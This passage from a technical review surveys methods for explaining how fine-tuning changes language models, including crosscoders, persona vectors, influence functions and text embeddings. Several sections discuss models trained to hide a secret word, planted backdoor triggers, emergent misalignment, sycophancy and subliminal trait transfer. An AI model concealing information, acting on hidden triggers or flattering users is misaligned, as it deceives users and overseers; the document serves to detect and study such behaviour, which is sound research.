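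The autoencoder learns from single activations, so it wasn't obvious that it could describe a difference between two. The researchers tested this with word analogies. For example, subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should produce a description that mentions "queen". At the most informative position, 80–87% of descriptions named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. The descriptions evidently depend on whether each activation is added or subtracted, unlike the cosine between two texts.

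The researchers then described the differences between base models and copies trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word for most of the copies. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks, so this test doesn't require a well-chosen question or any output from the fine-tuned model. On models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, the method did better than questioning them but worse than the best existing techniques.

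Sparse features can also make the change readable. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, with one shared list of features and a separate decoder for each model. To see whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a feature, they leave it out of the reconstruction and measure how much of it must be added back to reconstruct each model's activations accurately. A language model then labels the feature from the texts that activate it most. The method does not require the fine-tuning data.

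The paper tested whether the labels could predict which school and university subjects a model would get worse at after being trained to forget hazardous knowledge. The predictions were 92–98% accurate in three models, compared with 47% for random guessing. For a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code, the paper gives two different accuracy figures, 50% and 68%, so that result is hard to judge.

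A crosscoder trained on general text can miss small changes because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version that is biased towards small differences and produced no spurious features when the two models did not meaningfully differ. It is still unclear how much the extra training helps an investigator. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that a language model comparing the two models' outputs performs about as well as a method based on sparse features, and usually describes the differences more abstractly.

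### Persona vectors and projection difference

An investigator who can name the behaviour can use a more direct method. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) constructs directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy by averaging a model's activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't. Adding the resulting vector $v$ to the model's activations makes the trait stronger, which confirms that the direction affects behaviour.

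The same vector can score training data before any training takes place. Let $a(x,y)$ be the model's average activation on an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $y'$ be the answer that the model itself gives before fine-tuning. The projection difference of a training example is

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

In an invented example, one training answer has a projection of 4.0 onto a flattery vector, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 3.5, so the projection difference is 0.5. A second training answer has a projection of only 2.0, but the model's own answer to that prompt has −1.0, so the difference is 3.0. The second answer should teach the model more flattery, although its text is less flattering. A text embedding of the training answer alone can't capture this difference.

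For DPO, Goodfire adapts the idea by subtracting the activations of the rejected answer from those of the accepted one.

All of this assumes that a direction found in the earlier checkpoint has the same meaning in the later one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. Vectors for four traits, taken from checkpoints early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, still steered those traits in the finished chat model.

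Chen and colleagues used these vectors to identify data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Later studies compared the approach with methods that need more compute and tried it on a wider range of changes.

### How projection relates to influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, asked how projection difference relates to influence functions. Instead of the loss on one particular test answer, their version estimates how a training example affects the projection of a test prompt's activation onto $v$. Apart from the sign, the score for a training example $z$ is

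$$\nabla_\theta\big[v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. They get from this to projection difference in four steps:

1. Ignore the curvature by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix. The score is now the dot product of two gradients.
2. Split each gradient at the layer where $v$ was measured. With $g$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to that layer's activation, the score becomes $v^\top M g$. The matrix $M$ describes how a weight update that moves the activation on the training example also moves the activation on the test prompt.
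3. Replace $M$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $v^\top g$.
4. Replace $g$ with $a(x,y) - a(x,y')$. The idea is that training pushes the activation from the model's own answer towards the training answer.

Dropping the model's own answer as well gives an even simpler score, $v^\top a(x,y)$, which the researchers call the vector filter.

They describe projection difference as a first-order approximation of Concept Influence, but the last two steps are large. Step 4 is more a plausible substitution than a derivation. Step 3 assumes that a push on one prompt carries over unchanged to every other prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, provides some evidence on that assumption. In Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, activations on training and test prompts shifted in similar directions, more so when the two sets of prompts had occupied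 similar parts of activation space before fine-tuning. The approximation should therefore work best when the test prompts resemble the training data.

Kowal and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems. They ranked the examples with each method, trained new models without the highest-ranked ones, and had a language model score the new models for evil and sycophancy.

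Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and trait. For the evil trait in Qwen, the projection methods also beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training text was close to the test questions. On the maths data, which has no obvious connection with evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and projection difference became less reliable. For sycophancy in Qwen, though, projection difference was the best method on two datasets. The researchers suggest that subtracting the model's own answers helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic.

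The main advantage of the projection methods is speed, as these times for scoring 1,000 examples show.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | about the same |
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating and inverting the curvature matrix, so the real gap is wider. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because it requires the model to generate its own answer to every training prompt.

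Using a direction also makes attribution less dependent on the wording of a test answer. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to text about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, most of it from the harmful half of the data. So topic can skew a gradient method's results too, if the target is a single piece of text.

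The vector filter, which takes the least compute of the methods, did best on OpenAssistant, an ordinary chat dataset of which about 2–3% is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8.

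### Predicting how Olmo's values change

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used projections to predict many changes at once. They studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They found that SFT strengthened values related to safety and DPO then weakened them.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the research, describes the measurement. Each checkpoint answered 43,960 questions, each involving a choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and a statistical model used these judgements to score 265 values, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

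Researchers predicted the effect of DPO using only the preference data and the checkpoint from before DPO. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's. They then averaged these differences over the dataset and took the dot product of the average with a direction for each value. The predicted and actual rankings of the changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741.

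However, most of the change came from the model refusing less often after DPO. Many of the values have refusals among their strongest examples, so they rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues think their method probably just detected this shared tendency. The 265 predictions may therefore amount to little more than one correct prediction, that the model would become more compliant. That is still useful to know before training, but it isn't evidence that the method can predict changes in individual values.

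The study also compared activations directly with text embeddings, which few others have done. The researchers repeated the procedure on several models and datasets, replacing the activations with vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The embeddings did better than activations for SFT and worse for DPO, and activations were more consistent overall. The researchers wrote that the embeddings worked "surprisingly well for non-narrow datasets". An encoder can detect that a large set of example answers is openly cautious or playful, and the model may well learn that trait.

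The embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code. Training on it weakened some of Olmo's safety-related values, but the text contains only ordinary programming requests and flawed answers, with nothing about safety for an encoder to match. Activations gave a moderate correlation on this dataset. They depend on how the model itself represents the buggy code, and the model may associate that code with carelessness or harm in a way that a separate encoder doesn't.

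Activation differences failed on another dataset, a set of preferences about harmlessness. The accepted answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that the model would become safer. Instead it became less safe, because even the accepted answers were much worse than what Olmo would have written by itself. The method missed this because the subtraction it uses for DPO leaves out the model's own answer.

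Predicting the size of a change is harder still. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the base model's activations over a training set, then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" They tested this on datasets that give a model a preference without mentioning it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item.

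| Preferred item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two predictions are close, one is far too low and one has the wrong sign. The close ones are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. The method also subtracts nothing from the average, so the vector includes what is common to text in general as well as what is specific to the dataset.

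### When a probe has no target

To use projection difference or Concept Influence, an investigator must choose a trait to look for, and not every trait yields a usable vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure failed to produce one for some traits. For those traits, a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model could sometimes be used instead. If a vector is weak or badly constructed, finding no change along it is only weak evidence that the trait didn't change.

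Sparse features can supply a target when nobody knows what to look for. Kowal and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model trained to respond with hostility to a hidden trigger. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they selected crosscoder features that had changed unusually during that training and ran Concept Influence on them. The ranking separated the training examples that contained the trigger from harmless ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This is an easier problem than finding a subtle trait in a full-sized chat model, because the model was tiny and the hostile responses were crude.

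### Large internal changes with small effects

Blackwell, in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on four collections of text, with the same LoRA settings each time. He measured internal change with crosscoder features and output change with the KL divergence between next-token predictions. The results for the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, were:

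| Training text | Internal change (peak ratio) | Output change (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca instructions | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80, and Blackwell concludes that internal and output change "actively anti-correlate" in large models. Four points can't support that conclusion, because random ranks would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, a third of the time. Over all twelve models the correlation is +0.71, but this is also hard to interpret because larger models had higher values on both measures.

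The individual cases are more persuasive than the correlation. The model trained on advertising changed more than eight times as much internally as the one trained on instructions, but its outputs changed only about a third as much. Blackwell's explanation is that a model this large can already follow instructions, so fine-tuning only has to make it use existing features more, whereas training on advertising copy created new features that the model seldom used. The CKA results fit the first half of this explanation, since the instruction-trained model's activations changed a lot in the last 30% of its layers even though few of its sparse features did. Another possibility is that the advertising model's outputs would have changed more on prompts about products.

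Intervening on the features is a better test of whether they matter than correlating two measures of size. In the instruction-trained model, Blackwell pushed the features the crosscoder identified back towards their values in the base model. This partly reversed the change in the outputs, but doing the same to an equal number of random features did not.

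## Ranking training examples by text, activation and gradient similarity

An investigator who knows how fine-tuning changed a model can look for the training examples responsible. If the behaviour has a known direction in activation space, projection difference can rank them. Other methods need only a test example, which is a prompt and an answer that shows the behaviour. They score each training example by how similar its text, activations or gradients are to those of the test example, and the investigator reads the highest-scoring ones. These can be largely different examples depending on which kind of similarity the method uses.

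### How each method scores an example

Let $q$ be the test example and $z$ a training example. With an off-the-shelf encoder $e$, the score is the cosine of $e(q)$ and $e(z)$. BM25 instead adds up a contribution from each word $w$ that the two texts share:

$$\sum_{w \in q} \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,z)\,(k+1)}{f(w,z) + k\,(1 - b + b\,|z|/L)}$$

Here $f(w,z)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in training example $z$, $|z|$ is the example's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. The factor $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is larger for words that few examples contain. The fraction levels off as a word repeats, so its tenth occurrence adds much less than its first.

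RepSim (representation similarity) takes the cosine between the fine-tuned model's activations on two texts, usually at the final layer and last token. The formula looks like the one for embeddings, but these vectors change when the model's weights change.

The gradient dot product follows from a single step of training. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, restate the derivation from an earlier method called TracIn. If the model takes one step of plain gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, and the loss on the test example changes by approximately

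$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(q)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

Training on $z$ therefore makes the test answer more likely when the dot product is positive and less likely when it is negative. Embeddings have no equivalent of that negative score, because a low cosine between two texts only means they are unrelated. Adding up the dot products over several checkpoints gives a score for the whole training run.

Xia and colleagues made two changes for language models. They replaced the training gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimiser, would make. They also replaced the dot product with cosine similarity. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer and tends to be larger for short answers, so the dot product would have filled the list with short examples.

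An influence function estimates how a training example affects the finished model, rather than the next training step. Its score is $\nabla\ell(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$, where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. Large models have too many weights for $H$ to be computed exactly, so methods such as EK-FAC, LoGra and TRAK approximate it in different ways.

Even the gradient methods can rank the same training examples differently. Suppose a model has two weights, the test gradient is (1, 1), and $H$ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, so the loss curves much more sharply along the first weight than the second.

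| Training gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4.0 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 1.00 | 2.55 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.71 | 4.0 |

Each rule puts a different training example first.

### How much the rankings agree

In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth measured how much 12 methods for ranking training examples agreed with each other. Four methods used gradients (raw, scaled to length 1, adjusted for Adam, or adjusted for curvature). Three, including RepSim, used the model's internal states, and three, including BM25, counted shared words. The other two used current encoders with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

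The experiment covered seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a benchmark for tracing facts. For each of the resulting 35 models, each method scored and ranked 1,000 randomly chosen documents. The rank correlation between embeddings and gradients was negligible. Agreement between families of methods was low for every base model, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one unusual model.

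They also tested whether one method's scores could predict another's rankings. For each test example, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression on four fifths of them. The regression used the difference between a pair's scores under the first method to predict which document the second method ranked higher. On the remaining pairs, accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. When the methods came from different families, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only for combinations of an encoder and a word-counting method.

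This test can overstate how well two rankings agree. The regression fits a separate weight for each test example, and the weight can be negative, so two exactly opposite rankings would also get a perfect score. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.3 in either direction. Embeddings and gradients stayed at or below that level even though the regression could reverse one of the rankings.

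The generosity also affects how to read one result among the gradient scores. The curvature-adjusted scores had almost no rank correlation with the others, yet predictability between them was high. The rankings may have matched for some test examples and been reversed for others, which would cancel out in the average correlation. This is likelier than Schoenegger and Roth's explanation, that methods can agree about individual pairs without agreeing about the full ranking. They drew the pairs at random from the full ranking, so the two kinds of agreement should be nearly the same apart from the sign.

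Two methods can agree little over 1,000 documents and still agree on the top few. For the Olmo 3 models, Schoenegger and Roth read the five nearest neighbours of examples on which two methods agreed most and least. In the code example with the most agreement, an encoder and the raw gradients shared four of the five neighbours, all on the same programming task as the test example. In the case with the least agreement, most of the encoder's neighbours were related to the test example's subject, but the gradient neighbours had no apparent connection to it.

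The neighbours also show that current encoders capture more than topic. Refusals, statements that information was missing and fixed answers about the model's knowledge cutoff often appeared together, although their subjects were unrelated. This happened with the Nemotron encoder, RepSim and raw gradients. An encoder could therefore help an investigator find the source of new refusals, since refusals have a recognisable form. BM25 often matched examples merely because they shared a prompt template, such as instructions to adopt a persona.

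The study can't show which family is right, because it has no ground truth for influence. The researchers deliberately didn't test whether the top-ranked examples mattered to the model. When embeddings and gradients disagree, either or both could be wrong.

### When matching words beats gradients

One way to get a ground truth is to teach a model facts that exist nowhere else, so that only the documents stating a fact can have taught it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* does this with a benchmark called CATT, published in October 2026. It fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions that always return the same value, and on invented rules for sending objects to queues. Each test question uses wording that doesn't occur in the documents that state the fact. If $N$ documents state the fact, a method is scored by recall, the share of those documents that appear in its top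 $N$.

With 50 invented functions and one document for each, TRAK's recall was about 0.9. With 50 documents for each function, it was below 0.1. EK-FAC's recall fell less, from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. Adding distractors, which were documents in the same format as the test question but about irrelevant functions, reduced TRAK's recall to zero. On the queue rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

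BM25 performed well throughout because a function's unusual name appears both in the question and in the documents that define it. This is good evidence for matching text only when the behaviour comes with a distinctive word. The study didn't test an off-the-shelf encoder, which might do worse than BM25 here, since an invented name has no meaning for it to learn. RepSim was weak in every setting, possibly because a language model's activation at the last token mainly serves to predict the next one and may contain little information about facts earlier in the document.

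The gradient methods failed even though the evidence was in the text, and the researchers traced the failure to individual tokens. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, so its score is the average of its tokens' scores. Only a few tokens state the fact, and in a long document the noise from the other tokens outweighs them.

The usual training loss makes this dilution worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ relates to the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, by

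$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\big(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\big)$$

The better a model has learned a fact, the more confidently it predicts the fact's key token, so $1-p$ is smaller and the token contributes less to the score. At $p = 0.99$ the factor is 0.01, while for an unpredictable filler word with $p = 0.2$ it is 0.8.

To fix this, the researchers took gradients of the negative log-odds, which removes the factor, and then averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows recall for the plain gradient dot product on a model trained with 50 documents per function and distractors.

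| Gradient | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six gradient methods and all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one document about the queue rules, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With negative log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

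Changing the loss also helped on an existing benchmark in which researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained, but keeping only the top tokens made little difference there. Every CATT question has a one-token answer, and it is less clear which tokens to keep for a behaviour that spreads over a whole reply, such as flattery or hedging. An embedding also has a dilution problem, because one vector represents the entire document, and it provides no token scores that could be used to correct the problem.

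### Similar text with the opposite effect

BM25 can do better or worse than other methods on the same task, depending on how researchers built the benchmark. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured BM25 because the question and the supporting document shared names. They replaced some of the names in the training documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, and trained models on the altered facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 then recovered 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while RepSim and the cosine between gradients each recovered 63%. For the much weaker Pythia-1B, the gradient method recovered 49% and RepSim 38%.

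DATE-LM's test on unsafe data is its most relevant part for someone investigating a behaviour. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked the training set by similarity to other unsafe examples. They then repeated the test with safe refusals of toxic requests added to the ordinary data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, for Llama-3.1-8B and for a separate safety classifier.

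| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The refusals resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style, but they teach the model to do the opposite. Deleting the top-ranked examples would therefore remove some of the data that keeps the model safe. A gradient method could in principle give the refusals negative scores, yet LESS also lost accuracy. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, because it scores each example on its own, not by its similarity to another. Filtering a ranked list with a classifier or an LLM judge therefore makes sense when the behaviour is easy to define.

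DATE-LM includes no off-the-shelf encoder, but there is little reason to expect one to avoid this error. Schoenegger and Roth saw refusals grouped with other refusals, which would help, but a refusal often repeats the dangerous request, and encoders weigh subject matter heavily. The outcome probably depends on the ratio of request to answer in the text, so an investigator could try embedding only the answers.

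When Jiao and colleagues used the scores to choose training data for a target skill, the methods differed much less. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3 8B averaged 60.2 after training on three random selections, compared with 60.0 with LESS and 62.4 with a weighted version of RepSim. Scores for the random selections ranged from 59.4 to 60.9, so most of these differences are close to noise. LESS needed 11 times the computation of random selection.

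RepSim's good results mostly come from tests of whether two examples belong to the same category. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) used a test where every test example belonged to a known class, and a good method had to rank training examples of that class first. RepSim's accuracy and coverage were between 88.9% and 100% on all three datasets, and influence functions did consistently worse. But a training example can belong to the right class without having changed the model much, for instance when the model had already learned that class from hundreds of other examples.

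The same caution applies to representation gradient tracing (RepT), a method that combines activations with gradients, described in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). For each example, RepT joins the activation at the last token of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer. The gradient shows how that activation would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT then compares examples by the cosine similarity of these combined vectors. It uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer, or the last layer if no single layer stands out.

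The tests used ordinary instruction data with bad examples planted in it. One training set contained 4,750 harmless examples and 250 harmful ones. In another, 5% of the examples began with the trigger "TY" and had answers with altered sentiment. A third wrongly gave Na as the chemical symbol for silver. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve for Llama-3-8B.

| Planted data | RepT | Best gradient method |
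|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.000 | 0.642 |
| Trigger "TY" | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| Silver is Na | 0.998 | 0.675 |

RepT is much better than the gradient methods at finding these examples. It is less clear how much it improves on simpler methods, because the comparison includes neither BM25 nor an off-the-shelf encoder. Simpler methods might also do well, since harmful requests stand out from ordinary instructions and BM25 gives a high weight to rare words, such as an unusual trigger at the start of a prompt. Combining the activation and the gradient did work better than using either alone. However, the ground truth is which examples were planted, not how much each one changed the model.

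### Searching preference data with embedding differences

Text embeddings have been more useful for describing what a preference dataset teaches than for picking out individual examples. Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers' embeddings to get readable features. About four of the 32 features are active for a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for its length.

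The features lose little of the information in the embeddings, keeping 84% of their advantage over chance at predicting which answer people preferred. Adding the prompt to the embedded text didn't improve the predictions, possibly because answers tend to repeat the important parts of the prompt. In a dataset where people had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

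Developers can use the results to spot conflicts between datasets before training starts. In data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Training on both datasets could give a model conflicting signals about when to refuse.

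The researchers then used the refusal feature to find harmful examples in the LMArena data and changed their labels. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, without lowering overall performance. Changing the labels is a more direct test than comparing rankings because it shows that the examples found using the embeddings affected safety.

The method works here for three reasons that don't apply to every dataset. Each pair has a label for the direction of the preference, so the embeddings only have to show what differs. Refusals also look different from answers that comply. Finally, the features summarise thousands of pairs, which averages out errors that could put the wrong example at the top of a list.

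### Gradients follow the answer's format

Gradients depend on the model and the training loss, but they too are biased toward surface form. Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" to find examples of the reasoning a task needs. In September 2026, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* tested this claim by varying the task and the answer format separately.

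The researchers took five benchmarks covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and computer code. They rewrote each in seven answer formats: True/False, Yes/No, four kinds of multiple choice (with options labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d) and JSON, a structured data format. This gave 35 datasets, and any two examples from them could share a task, a format, both or neither. The researchers computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset, leaving out the weights that store individual tokens so that two answers wouldn't match merely because both contained the letter B.

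Gradients vary a lot even within one dataset, which pushes every average cosine towards zero. To correct for this, the researchers divided the average cosine between two datasets by the typical cosine within them:

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

For instance, if examples from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.08 and examples within each dataset averaged 0.20, the corrected value would be 0.4.

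That was roughly the result for different tasks with the same type of answer. For the same task with different types of answer, the corrected cosine was close to 0, no higher than for datasets that had nothing in common. For example, a trivia question and a maths problem produce similar gradients if both are multiple-choice, but the gradient of a multiple-choice maths problem is unrelated to that of the same problem in True/False form. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and from early in pretraining to the end of post-training.

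The examples that LESS selected show a matching skew. For each of three benchmarks, LESS chose 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, and Xia and colleagues had published these selections. For MMLU, which is multiple choice, examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, whose answers include step-by-step reasoning, examples with such reasoning were 2.4 times as common. For TydiQA, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, short answers were 1.9 times as common. The ratios are approximate because a simple rule-based program classified the answer formats, and it agreed with human labels about 90% of the time.

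Whether this is a fault depends on what the investigator wants to know. The dot product estimates how a training example changes the loss on the whole test answer. If that answer is a single letter, the model has to learn to reply with a letter, and any multiple-choice example helps teach that, so a high score for such an example is a correct prediction. *Form Over Content* acknowledges that training data in the right format often raises benchmark scores, and objects only to the claim that the selected examples share a skill with the target.

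Gradient similarity's sensitivity to format becomes a fault when someone reads the ranking as an explanation of a behaviour. Suppose a fine-tuned model flatters a user in a bulleted list. The gradient of that answer reflects both the flattery and the bullets, so the highest-scoring training examples may be harmless lists. One remedy is to write a second answer to the same prompt, in the same format but without the flattery, and use the gradient of the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods. Much of what the answers share should cancel, as it does in DPO. This wouldn't suit every investigation. In the OLMo 2 case, formatting instructions set off the harmful compliance, so an investigator would want to keep those instructions in the prompt and give both answers the same format.

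It is also unclear how far the result extends to ordinary conversation. Six of the seven formats have answers of a single word, letter or digit, which contain little besides their format. A page of advice has many more tokens whose gradients could reflect its content.

Still, text and gradient similarity seem to group examples differently. An encoder would probably place the multiple-choice and True/False versions of a maths problem close together because they ask the same question, but their gradients are unrelated. This may partly explain why Schoenegger and Roth found so little correlation between embeddings and gradients.

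### Training an encoder on measured effects

Embeddings could fail at attribution because a vector made from text alone can't carry the necessary information, or because developers train encoders for a different purpose. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, separated these explanations by keeping the encoder and changing what it learns. Their method, AirRep, works like this:

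1. Draw many random subsets of 1,000 examples from a large training set.
2. Fine-tune a copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each subset.
3. Measure each copy's loss on a set of held-out test examples.
4. Train the encoder so that, for each test example, subsets that led to a lower loss get higher scores.

The encoder starts as GTE-Small, an off-the-shelf model with 30 million parameters that turns a text into 384 numbers. To score a subset $S$, AirRep combines the vectors of its examples:

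$$f(q,S) = e(q)\cdot\sum_{z \in S}\alpha_z\,e(z), \qquad \alpha_z \propto \exp\big(|e(q)\cdot e(z)|\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_z$ give more influence to the examples most relevant to the test example, since a prediction usually depends on only a few of them. For a pair of subsets, the loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, weighted by how much their measured effects differed. Small differences get zero weight because they may be due to chance in training. This resembles the contrastive training of an ordinary encoder, except that "relevant" means that the data lowered the model's loss. The training data came from the results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs.

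To evaluate AirRep, they fine-tuned the language model on 100 new random subsets from each of four datasets that AirRep hadn't trained on. They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects for each test example. The table shows the average correlation, multiplied by 100. LoGra is an approximate influence function.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
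|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small, untrained for attribution | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| The language model's last-layer activations | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| LoGra | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 | 26.2 |

The off-the-shelf encoder was barely better than guessing on the three instruction datasets. Nearly all of its average score comes from SafeRLHF, where it matched LoGra. SafeRLHF mixes safe and unsafe answers, and an encoder can recognise the difference that affects the loss from the text.

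Activation similarity did even worse, although the activations come from the model under study. RepSim succeeded in the category tests, but those tests involved finding examples of the same kind, while these correlations compare a score with what happened after training.

Most of AirRep's improvement comes from its training objective. Training the encoder with a plain average of the vectors raised the correlation from 7.7 to 19.8, about two thirds of the total gain, and training with the weighted sum added the rest. Adding the weighted sum to the original GTE-Small without training made almost no difference. Much of the problem is therefore what off-the-shelf encoders learn to treat as similar. But GTE-Small is a small encoder from 2023, and the newer ones that Schoenegger and Roth used might have started with a higher correlation.

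An encoder trained on the effects in Qwen2.5-0.5B also worked for larger models, predicting effects in versions with up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient methods did. Once trained, AirRep was about 80 times faster than LoGra and needed a fiftieth of the storage. The researchers estimate that a version trained from scratch uses less total compute than LoGra after about 475,000 examples, including the compute for the fine-tuning runs.

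Training on measured effects reduces accuracy on some tasks. In SafeRLHF, the top-ranked example had the same safety label as the test example 90.6% of the time with GTE-Small and 87.2% with AirRep. The researchers suggest that AirRep's training data contained no harmful content from which to learn the distinction.

AirRep shares some limits with any score based on text alone. Its vectors don't depend on the model under study, so it can only predict effects that related models share. It was trained on changes in average loss after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate every answer. For DPO, it would need the preference labels as a separate input and training data from new fine-tuning runs. Even on the data it was built for, its correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained.

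## Training text that gives no sign of its effect

Any score based on text alone, including AirRep's, can work only if an example's text indicates how training on it will change the model. In several recent experiments, training changed a model in ways that someone reading the data could hardly have guessed. Training on lists of numbers gave a model a favourite animal, and training on flawed code made a model hostile to people.

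### Numbers that pass on a preference

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model (the teacher) can pass a trait to another (the student) through data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
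2. Discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid examples remain.
3. Fine-tune the student on these examples, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and sample 100 answers to each.

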